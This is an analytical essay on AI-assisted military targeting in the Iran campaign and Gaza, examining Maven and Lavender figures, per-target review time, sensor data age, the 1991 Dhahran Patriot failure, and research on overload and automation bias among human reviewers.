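When the volume rises from 1,000 recommendations a day to 5,000, the number of mistakes that pass review rises fifteenfold, from 10 a day to 150. Volume alone accounts for a factor of five, since 50 mistakes a day would pass even if reviewers still caught 80 percent. The remaining factor of three comes from reviewers missing 60 percent of the wrong recommendations instead of 20 percent. To keep the total at 10 a day, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent.

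Better software might achieve that. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, also argues that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes. The table includes that benefit. At 1,000 recommendations a day, the human check cuts the share of mistakes from 5 percent to 1 percent. At 5,000 a day, the share falls only to 3 percent, because most of the benefit depends on the person having time to look.

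The stronger defence of Maven concerns how analysts spend their time. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) recalls analysts "swiveling between eight disconnected screens", and Drew Cukor estimated that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering material. If that proportion held for the 72 minutes in the table, only about 2 minutes went into judging the target. A reviewer who receives the evidence already assembled on one screen and has 7.2 minutes could think about it for more than three times as long as before. With 86 seconds, the reviewer would have less thinking time than under the old system. So a tenfold increase in output may be compatible with better review, but a fiftyfold increase with the same staff probably is not.

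### What Maven's figures count

The numbers in this illustration come from Maven's reported output. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before the system, which puts the earlier pace at about 100. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the Maven programme, gave Manson matching ratios, saying that computer vision increased speed tenfold and language models increased it a further fivefold.

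Processing a target is only the first of four steps that can end in a strike. The software may process a truck by combining reports about it and putting it on the map. It may then recommend the truck as a target, a person may approve the recommendation, and an aircraft may attack the truck. Some candidates drop out at each step, so the numbers processed, recommended, approved and attacked in one day could be very different.

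Accounts of the Iran campaign often treat generating targets and striking them as the same thing. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS writes that Maven helped to *strike* more than 1,000 in the same period. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson also says 1,000 were struck, but adds that this was "not exclusively down to AI". If both figures are exact, the US attacked practically everything the software suggested that day, which would be alarming. More likely, writers have used one round number for two different steps.

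The total for the whole campaign has a similar problem. Stanley spoke of "13,000 targets in 38 days", but the summary above that Breaking Defense article gives the figure as 13,000 airstrikes, and Kane and Chaudhry also write of 13,000 strikes. These counts can differ widely because a target may need several strikes and a strike may use several bombs. According to CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*, the US used about 1.5 munitions per target in the first month of the 2003 Iraq war because some missed or did not work. In the first days of the Iran war, Airwars estimated that Israel attacked about 2,000 targets in four days, while the Israeli military reported 2,500 strikes and more than 5,000 bombs at about the same time.

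### The tempo of the Iran campaign

Counts of targets struck are the best public measure of the campaign's pace. The Jerusalem Post reported Central Command's running totals for the first three days, and Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* gives the total after 10 days. In the later rows, 11,000 is the Trump administration's figure, which Democracy Now! reported as the war entered its 32nd day, and 13,000 is Stanley's. All the totals are rounded.

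| Days since the campaign began | US targets struck so far | Average per day since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 3 | 1,700 | 500 |
| 10 | 5,000 | About 470 |
| 31 | 11,000 | About 290 |
| 38 | 13,000 | About 290 |

Other reports, including Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), put the first day's total at 1,000 targets. In the Bloomberg report, Admiral Cooper calls the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The first day was exceptional, as the average over 38 days was 342 targets a day. US forces took 10 days to strike 5,000 targets, the number Maven could reportedly process in one day.

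Aircraft and weapons seem to have set much of this pace. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests that commanders held back at first because long-range missiles were scarce and cost about $3.5 million each. After day 10 the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, as aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. Faster software could not raise the number of strikes beyond what the available pilots and missiles could carry out.

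This weakens any claim that reviewers in the Iran war had only 86 seconds per target. At 342 targets a day, the imagined cell of five would have 21 minutes for each target struck. But reviewers also check candidates that nobody attacks. If they checked five candidates for every target struck, they would have about 4 minutes for each candidate. Public reports do not give the real ratio.

Officers also didn't have to review the first day's targets on that day. Klare reports that the White House total includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,450 belonging to Iran's industrial base. Staff could have checked a factory weeks before the war, though they would have had much less choice about when to check a mobile missile launcher. Dividing a day's strikes by its working minutes is therefore a poor way to judge how carefully anyone checked the targets.

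### The missing numbers on review

Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that Maven and a related data platform had cut "targeting timelines" from days to seconds, and that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. The testimony does not define either phrase. The seconds may refer to work inside the software, and the hours to the time staffs and units need to agree on a plan. If so, people are still by far the slowest part of the process, even after a large improvement.

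The testimony also gives the number of Maven users, but these may include logistics officers or generals looking at the map. It does not include how many people reviewed targets, how long they took or how many recommendations they rejected. The other accounts of the campaign omit these figures too. Most of the measures the Pentagon has released concern the machines. According to Breaking Defense, peak daily use of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes and generates, rose by 4,425 percent during the campaign, to about 45 times its previous level. Stanley said at a conference that his biggest fear was "can we keep up?", referring to computing power.

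In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, a US Army cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. If half of the 20 were on duty at any time and did nothing but check targets, each target would get 14.4 minutes of one person's time at 1,000 targets a day and under 3 minutes at 5,000. In practice they also had other work. Matching the older cell's performance doesn't show that they made as few mistakes.

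Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has claimed a larger gain. He said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks, as Democracy Now! reported. Working 12 hours a day, that person would have had about 5 minutes per target. Sankar's company sells the software, and he was describing planning, which other people may have reviewed later. His figures imply a gain of more than a thousandfold per worker, while the Scarlet Dragon comparison implies about a hundredfold.

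Klare reports that many analysts expect more errors as people get less time to review each target. The queue model and the invented error rates show why that is plausible, but public evidence doesn't establish that review time per target fell in the Iran campaign. There are only individual accounts, such as Manson's story, reported by GZERO Media, of an artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". A record of rejected recommendations would help, but a rejection rate of one in a thousand could mean either that the software was excellent or that reviewers had stopped looking. Investigators could tell which by having a second team recheck a random sample without a deadline.

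## Networked sensors and out-of-date information

A reviewer can spend an hour on a target and still approve the wrong strike if the information is old. Data age is the time since a sensor or a person last observed that the information was true. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) calculates it as the current time minus the time stamp of the newest report received.

Suppose a drone photographs a moving truck once a minute, and each picture takes 10 seconds to reach the map. The truck's position on the map is 10 seconds old when a picture arrives, 70 seconds old just before the next one replaces it, and 40 seconds old on average. At 15 metres a second, the truck may travel 600 metres from that position in 40 seconds. If an officer thinks for another 20 seconds and no new picture arrives, it may be 900 metres away. The map may redraw itself every second, which makes an old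 position look current.

Software can move the symbol along the road at the truck's last known speed, but this works only until the driver turns or stops. The error grows more slowly for an object that drifts at random. *The Age of Information* (Yates and Kaul, 2016) shows that such an object's average squared error grows in proportion to the age of the data, so the typical error doubles when the data are four times as old.

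### How many reports become one picture

A drone camera, a radar and a radio receiver may all pick up the same truck. To show it as one symbol, software has to time-stamp each report, transmit it, match it to an object, merge the matching reports and display the result.

Each sensor timestamps its reports with its own clock, which usually gets the time from navigation satellites such as GPS. *Impact Analysis of Time Synchronization Error in Airborne Target Tracking* (2024) simulated a radar and a radio receiver tracking one drone, with one clock ahead and the other behind. Tracking became noticeably worse once the error passed a tenth of a second. At half a second, the software showed the drone as two for a while. A clock error of 0.24 seconds was enough to misplace a drone flying at 10 metres a second by more than 2 metres, but at 40 metres a second, 0.05 seconds was enough. An operator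 who saw the extra drone on the screen would have no reason to suspect a clock error.

Transmission adds delay because military radios often cannot carry every measurement. In *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*, Bath (2002) compared software projections of aircraft positions 2 seconds and 14 seconds ahead. The region where the aircraft might be was about three times as wide at 14 seconds as at 2 seconds if the original measurements were rough, and five times as wide if they were precise.

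Reports can also arrive in the wrong order. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes software for driverless race cars that handles a late report by returning to a saved state, adding the report and recalculating everything since. A military system could correct its picture in the same way, but an officer who has already given an order based on the earlier picture may not notice the correction.

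Matching is difficult because a radar echo does not identify the object that caused it. Software groups echoes into a track, the record of one object's movements, mainly by position. When two aircraft fly close together, their tracks can swap. Bath points out that if a hostile and a friendly aircraft swap tracks after the crew has labelled the hostile one, the missile will go to the friendly one. Stricter matching rules prevent some swaps but may split one aircraft into two tracks. The crew may then fire twice at one target, or stop trusting the picture because they know from other sources that only one aircraft is there.

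Merging data from different sources can hide how old each piece is. A map symbol may combine a building's position from live video with a description of its use that someone entered years ago, and the live video makes the whole entry look current.

The display can also mislead people when their sensors work normally. Lincoln Laboratory (2002), a research centre that tested radar tracking for US air traffic control, noted that an aircraft's symbol can "hop" when the display switches between radars that disagree slightly. Controllers responded by keeping aircraft further apart, which was safe but meant fewer aircraft could use the airspace. A ship's crew under attack may not be able to add a similar safety margin. On USS Vincennes, a reused track number added to the confusion before the ship shot down an airliner in 1988.

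### Facts that change slowly

Buildings don't move, so a record of a building's position can be years old and still correct. But its use can change, as when a barracks closes or a clinic opens, and a new satellite picture of the roof may not show the difference. An outdated record of a building's use seems to have contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

A record's age is a poor guide to whether such facts are still correct, because a ten-year-old record may be right when a week-old one is wrong. Yates and colleagues mention a measure from research on stored web pages that counts time only from when the stored copy becomes wrong. This suits buildings better than age does, but a headquarters can't calculate it without rechecking the building.

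Faster targeting makes old records more dangerous because analysts can recheck a smaller share of them before they are used. Suppose 2 percent of the buildings in a database change use each year and nobody has rechecked the entries for five years, so about 10 percent are wrong. If analysts can recheck 20 buildings a day, they can cover a fifth of the list when software recommends 100 a day, but only 2 percent when it recommends 1,000. These rates are hypothetical, but the problem is general, because processing records faster doesn't make it any faster to check whether they are still accurate.

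### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot air defence unit that covered the area, did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

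After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then processed only echoes from that area, called the range gate. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer did not process the missile's echoes.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by one tenth. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut off the remaining digits. Arnold (1996), in *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, puts the resulting error at about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth of a second counted. Over 100 hours this adds up to

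0.000000095 × 10 × 60 × 60 × 100 = 0.34 seconds.

GAO calculated how far the error would move the range gate:

| Hours since the system started | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere, GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. Army officials told the auditors that a Patriot cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 percent. That happens after about 20 hours of running, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

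A slow clock alone should not have caused this failure. The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times are wrong by nearly the same amount, the error almost disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains why the error remained. Programmers had adapted the software to fast missiles and added a more accurate way to convert the time, but they did not insert it in all of the about half a dozen places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full error of 0.34 seconds.

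People had two weeks to prevent the failure. On February 11 the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed a 20 percent shift after 8 hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, but officials did not use the data to work out when the system would stop working. They assumed that other units did not run it for that long, since its designers had meant it to spend only a few hours in one place. They released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. According to GAO, the software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the failure. In the meantime, the crew could have reset the clock by turning the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

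According to Army documents cited in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), Major Larry Hollars, the battalion's commander, watched the Scud come within about 20 miles of the air base and saw that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. At 3,750 miles an hour, a missile covers that distance in 19 seconds. Even if Hollars had known the cause, he would not have had time to restart the computer, which would have taken at least three times as long.

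Dhahran is an unusually clear case of lost timing, because the computer's error was almost entirely about when something had happened. But a correct clock might not have saved the soldiers. The Army's investigators concluded that the software fault was the most likely cause, but that nobody would ever know the exact cause. Skeel adds that there were serious doubts that Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

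### Attention on a crowded battlefield

The crew at Dhahran lacked one important number, but people can also miss an important number because they receive too many others. This is why Kott and colleagues expected human attention, or "human cognition bandwidth", to be the tightest limit on a battlefield full of devices. If each of a million devices in a square kilometre sent one short message per hour, about 278 messages would arrive per second. At two seconds per message, more than 550 people would have to read without a break to keep up.

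Experts at the scientists' planning meeting guessed that software would have to compress the data by a factor of at least a million billion. The paper proposes layers of "information brokers", programs that filter and combine reports before a soldier sees them, starting inside the sensors themselves. It acknowledges that these layers would make the underlying data harder to find. The brokers may therefore save soldiers reading time but make it slower to check a summary they doubt.

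The claim is a forecast, and none of the papers that make it measures how much information soldiers can handle. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, wrote more cautiously that cognitive bandwidth "may become" the tightest limit, for intelligent machines as well as people. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, repeated this wording and added that information does more harm than good unless it is useful. Bath's results show that radio capacity can still be the tighter limit, especially when an enemy jams the signals. But human attention is harder to expand than a radio link, so the forecast is plausible wherever communications are good.

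Maven already combines far more sources than one person could follow. It drew on 179 at Central Command in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number had grown significantly since. In May 2026 GZERO Media, citing Katrina Manson, put it at more than 179 data feeds. An officer who looked at 179 feeds for 10 seconds each would need about half an hour, and by then the first would be half an hour out of date, so software has to combine them. This can also make the picture more current, because staff no longer have to copy detections by hand between systems. Manson worries that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check its output.

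### False and hostile data

Even current reports can be wrong because a sensor may develop a fault. *Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion* (2020) describes software that tries to predict such errors and exclude suspicious data. Deception by an enemy is harder to filter out. Kott and colleagues warn that an enemy can repeat a harmless pattern until the software learns to treat it as normal, then hide an attack inside it.

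An enemy can also disrupt the timing by jamming GPS or broadcasting a false signal. GPS can fail without an attack too, as it did around Denver's airport in January 2022, when it was unreliable for 33 hours and clocks that depended on it drifted. A clock accurate to two parts per million would drift by about 0.24 seconds in 33 hours, the same error that put the slower drone in the simulation more than 2 metres out of place.

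### When another sensor helps

More sensors can also solve many of these problems. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995) describes a US Navy network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft, so that if one radar temporarily loses a target, the others fill the gap. Bath calculates that pooling the measurements of two identical radars doubles the update rate and cuts the error from a target's unexpected turns by three quarters. Kott and colleagues add that many varied sensors make deception harder because "lying consistently is difficult".

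These gains depend on good timing and on knowing each sensor's errors. In the drone simulation, the combined track was worse than the separate ones when the sensors' clocks differed by enough. A second sensor also adds little if the first is ten times as precise.

The network needs spare capacity too. Suppose each sensor sends six reports a minute, at random moments, over a shared link that can carry 60 a minute on average and sends them in order of arrival. Formulas from Yates and Kaul give these average data ages:

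| Sensors | All watch the same truck | Each watches a different truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 seconds | 11.0 seconds |
| 5 | 3.5 seconds | 11.7 seconds |
| 8 | 5.5 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| 9 | 10.2 seconds | 18.5 seconds |
| 10 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Five sensors on one truck make the information much more current, but with nine, almost all of that gain is lost because new reports wait behind old ones. If the link instead drops an old report whenever a new one comes in, the average age of the information from nine sensors falls to about 2 seconds in the same model. This works less well when every report takes the same fixed time to send, because constant interruptions then prevent most of them from getting through. A staff that restarts its assessment with each new report has the same problem, which Kott's list of malfunctions includes as "thrashing". Dropping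 an old report is also safe only if the new one contains everything that still matters, and a picture of a closed door does not show that a family went in earlier.

A new sensor can lengthen or shorten the delay in reviewing targets, depending on what it adds. The team in the queue example can check 60 cases an hour and receives 54. If a new sensor finds three more possible targets an hour, the average time per case, including the wait, doubles from 10 minutes to 20. If the sensor instead gives a clearer view of the existing targets and shortens each check from 60 seconds to 50, the team can handle 72 cases an hour and the average falls to just over 3 minutes. Another sensor therefore shortens the delay only if it raises the number of cases the team can properly check by more than the number it adds. A commander may still accept a longer queue if the extra targets are missile launchers about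 to fire.

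## How operators respond to time pressure

When a queue keeps growing, reviewers usually spend less time on each case, skip some cases, or rely more on the software. Review capacity is fixed in the queue formula, but reviewers can increase it for a while if they accept more mistakes.

### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

People who decide faster tend to make more errors because they stop gathering evidence sooner. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. Suppose an analyst watches drone video to judge whether a truck carries a missile launcher. Each two-second look gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, the looks are independent, and the analyst goes with the majority. The analyst would be right 70 percent of the time after one look and about 84 percent of the time after five looks, which take ten seconds.

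| Looks | Time | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 70% |
| 3 | 6 seconds | 78% |
| 5 | 10 seconds | 84% |
| 9 | 18 seconds | 90% |
| 15 | 30 seconds | 95% |

An analyst who shortens a check from 30 seconds to 18 loses 5 percentage points of accuracy. Shortening it from 10 seconds to 2 saves less time but loses 14 points, so rushing does the most harm when the analyst is already short of time. A longer check helps only if it gives the analyst new evidence. For example, if a tarpaulin covers a truck's load, looking at the same picture again reveals nothing more.

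The number of possible answers also affects how long people take. Taylor (1971), in *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload*, reviewed experiments in which people pressed the key that matched a lamp. In 1952 Hick found that their reaction time followed the formula

time = *b* × log(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of equally likely lamps and *b* is a constant. Going from one lamp to three doubles the time, and going from three to seven adds the same amount again. Choosing a weapon is much more complicated than pressing a key, but even this simple task takes longer when there are more options.

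People can also start to respond before they know what they are looking at. In a 1962 experiment that Taylor describes, people reacted to an image just as quickly when a second image hid it so soon that they had only an impression of movement. People can correct such a response if they have enough time, but in a hurry they may act on the first impression alone.

### Seven responses to overload

James G. Miller, who directed a mental health research institute at the University of Michigan, thought that overload affects nerve cells, individuals and whole groups in similar ways. He based this on a survey of more than a thousand articles (*Information Input Overload and Psychopathology*, 1960). In his account, as input increases, output keeps pace at first, then levels off, and finally falls. Taylor cites a 1957 experiment that shows this pattern. People responded to numerals on a screen, and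 as the numerals came faster, they made more errors, until the amount of information they passed on correctly began to drop.

When the volume rose fivefold in the invented example, the five target reviewers still caught more wrong recommendations in total, 100 a day instead of 40. If Miller's curve applies to them, that total would also fall beyond some pace, as in the curve's final drop.

Miller listed seven ways of coping with overload. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel gives a slightly different version of the list in *Invisible Trade-offs and Visible Consequences* (2019). The military examples in the table are imagined.

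| Response | What people do | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leave some items out | An analyst never opens the last 40 reports of a shift |
| Error | Handle an item wrongly | A radar operator types the wrong track number |
| Queuing | Put items off until later | A legal adviser leaves the difficult targets for the night shift |
| Filtering | Deal with some kinds of item and ignore others | A targeting cell reads only reports about missile launchers |
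| Approximation | Give a less precise answer | An officer marks vehicles "hostile" or "not hostile" without identifying them |
| Parallel channels | Divide the work among more people or machines | A headquarters gives half of the map to a second team |
| Escape | Leave the task or deny that there is a problem | An operator switches off an alarm that keeps sounding |

Hollnagel stresses that such compromises are part of ordinary work and usually serve people well. A cell that reads reports about launchers first may be doing what its commander wants. But reasonable shortcuts can combine badly. If one analyst skips routine reports, expecting a colleague to read them, and the colleague reads only summaries, a warning in a routine report may reach nobody.

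A commander can also see some of the responses much more easily than others. Software can count the cases in a queue, but it can't measure how carefully someone checked them. If approximations and omissions have shortened the queue, the commander may conclude that the staff can handle more.

AI can be a response to overload. Hollnagel gives AI that monitors surveillance video as an example of bringing in extra help, which Miller would call a parallel channel. Maven does this for drone footage, but other people must then handle its detections, so the overload may move from the people who search to the people who approve.

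Taylor had doubts about the theory behind Miller's curve, that a person is like a communication channel with a fixed capacity. Presenting items faster clearly made people worse at these tasks, but enlarging the set of possible numerals or letters often had little effect. Practice also mattered a great deal. This means overload depends on how familiar people are with the work, so a count of incoming messages alone can't show whether a staff is overloaded.

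### Bundling, deferring and changing the settings

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, predict how officers will cope when AI presents decisions faster than they can make them. They compare these officers to two characters in the television comedy *I Love Lucy* who have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, the characters hide the chocolates they miss in their mouths, clothes and hats. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and has the belt run faster.

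Hill and Gerras think overloaded officers can ask for help, give up or improvise. Help may be unavailable because everyone else is busy too, and military culture discourages giving up. Hill and Gerras therefore expect officers to improvise in three ways.

A commander may bundle decisions by approving many AI recommendations at once. For example, approving an attack on "all launchers in the valley" might authorise strikes on 30 trucks without the commander considering any of them separately. Hill and Gerras argue that such a commander is only on the loop rather than in it. This seems too strong as a general rule, because bundling removes human judgment only if nobody has checked the individual trucks beforehand.

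An officer may also accept the AI's recommendations without making the required checks. This is the most tempting improvisation because it takes the least effort and leaves a record that looks like a normal approval.

Third, officers might change the system's settings without permission. They might mark decisions as less urgent to send them to a lower level, give themselves longer to respond, switch from detailed reports to summaries, or let the software handle more cases automatically. A change that relieves one desk can cause trouble elsewhere if the system is tightly coupled, meaning that one part's action affects the next too quickly for anyone to catch an error. For example, if a headquarters extended its response time from 2 minutes to 10 without telling the air unit, aircraft would arrive over their targets without permission to attack or enough fuel to wait.

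Hill and Gerras use these predictions to argue against human approval in the fastest kinds of war. Their evidence is thin, because the essay contains no experiment or study of a targeting staff. Two quotations from Israeli officers support their claims about volume and deference, but Hill and Gerras give no example of anyone changing a targeting system's settings without permission.

### Experiments on automation bias

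Psychologists have studied deference to the machine more than the other ways operators improvise under time pressure. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. It can lead to errors of commission, such as approving a strike on a farm truck because the software labels it a launcher, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a real launcher because the software drew no box around it.

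Amoroso and colleagues give several reasons to expect operators to accept the software's recommendation more often when time is short. The recommendation is already on the screen, whereas finding evidence against it takes effort. People tend to adjust too little from the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Officers may also follow the software to avoid blame, since one who wrongly overrules it is personally responsible, while one who follows it can blame the software.

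In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested such deference on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. In their study, published in 2024, over-reliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) then gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds without a time limit, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

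In most rounds, participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could see all the features they needed, the estimated chance of following a wrong recommendation was 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but the description made almost no difference to the matched civilians.

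Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took part three years after the civilians, when people had more experience with AI. They also did better in practice, answering 77 percent correctly against the civilians' 52 percent, which is little better than guessing between two answers. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, but the model can't adjust for every difference between cadets at a military academy and people who answer an online survey.

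The paper also reports that participants rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of their rounds, and civilians in 45.1 percent. These figures probably exaggerate distrust of AI. The paper describes them as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' total is 516 rounds. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, so the 236 cadets would have produced about 524 easier AI rounds in all. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The figures for wrong advice don't have this problem, because they count only participants who changed an answer.

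Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about targeting. Participants answered before they saw the advice, while a Maven user often sees the software's yellow box first and never forms an independent opinion. Participants might have deferred more if they had seen the advice first. Every test round also had a time limit, and the paper doesn't separate the results for the 7-second and 10-second limits, so the results show who relied on AI under time pressure but not whether the pressure caused that reliance.

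*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on people examining pathology tissue samples with AI advice. Contrary to expectations, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though according to the paper this may reflect how the experiment created the pressure. It seemed to make the bias more harmful, since performance fell by more than the shortage of time alone would explain. Still, the general decline in performance under time pressure was smaller with AI advice than without it.

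Estimates show the difference between frequency and severity most clearly. Suppose a building contains 10 people and the software reports 2. An officer who first estimates 10 might lower that to 8 with plenty of time, or to 4 when hurried. The officer defers to the software once in either case, but the hurried error is three times as large. An officer who can only approve or reject a strike cannot defer by degrees, so it is less clear how the pathology result would apply.

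Studies of automation bias may disagree partly because they use different participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that did used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. When studies with experts on realistic tasks did find bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. A targeting officer has more reason to be careful than an online worker, but commanders who reward the number of approvals give the officer a similar incentive to work quickly.

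Better software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who sees a program get one case in 20 wrong is regularly reminded why checking matters, but if the program is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, the reviewer may have stopped checking by the time an error comes. The total number of mistakes can still fall, because the more accurate program makes fewer errors for the reviewer to miss.

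### The testimony on Lavender

The best-known account of such deference in war concerns Lavender, a program that Israel reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants and possible bombing targets. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers gave the account to two connected news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. One officer, whom Hill and Gerras quote, said they spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human" except as a stamp of approval. Another described an endless list, with 36,000 targets still waiting.

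According to the summary in Amoroso and colleagues, operators used the 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was male. The reports also said that users regarded about 10 percent of Lavender's results as errors, some of which involved people with little or no connection to a militant group. If that rate applied to a list of 36,000, about 3,600 entries would be wrong, and checking the person's sex would not remove any of the men listed by mistake.

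The Israeli military rejected this account when it appeared in April 2024 and denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, also think the first reports were probably wrong to suggest that operators had only seconds to decide. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

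The officer's own figures somewhat support the idea that time was not the main constraint. If "dozens" meant 60 targets a day, the checks took 20 minutes in total. Someone who did nothing else in an eight-hour shift could have spent 8 minutes on each target. The officer may have had many other duties, or superiors may have regarded 20 seconds as enough.

Commanders can create time pressure themselves. Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced shortage of time, as opposed to an inherent one, such as that set by a missile's flight time. One source described a targeting division as a factory where superiors judged people by how many targets they generated. Commanders can also remove this pressure, for example by no longer rewarding the number of targets.

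The testimony is specific and comes from people who said they used Lavender, but it is anonymous and the military disputes it. Accounts from a few officers also can't show how most reviewers behaved. The public accounts of both Lavender and Maven include no records of review times or rejections.

### Experts who decide quickly

People can decide quickly without being careless. In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders and found that they seldom compared several options. They recognised a fire as a familiar type, thought of a response that usually worked, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw no serious problem, they acted. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. Time pressure may do little harm to an expert who works this way, because the expert doesn't need time to compare options.

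Laboratory work on practice fits this account. Taylor cites a 1959 experiment in which people first responded more slowly to four possible lights than to two, but the difference disappeared with enough practice. The expert studies in the 2025 survey are also consistent with it, since people who knew the task well deferred less to AI. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer for AI, suggests in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that an inexperienced leader may defer more than an "old hand", though he offers no data.

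In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's quick judgment. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate what is happening, and the expert must have had long practice with clear feedback. They also agreed that people's confidence in their intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

A fire commander meets both conditions fairly well, because fires follow physical laws and a wrong decision soon has visible results. A radar crew can get good practice against known types of missile in a simulator, although real attacks are rare and may look different. The conditions are harder to meet for someone who reviews AI-generated targets, because an enemy tries to remove or fake the cues and the reviewer may never learn who was in a destroyed building. Someone who has approved 5,000 targets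 without hearing how they turned out has had little opportunity to learn which ones were wrong.

Without that feedback, quick recognition can turn into what Hollnagel calls similarity matching, where a person reasons that "it looks like X so it probably is X". He lists this among the ways people cope with too little information. That shortage can result from the shortcuts they use to cope with too much information. An expert and a novice may both recognise a launcher in two seconds and feel equally sure, but the expert has also seen many trucks that looked like launchers and later learned they were not.

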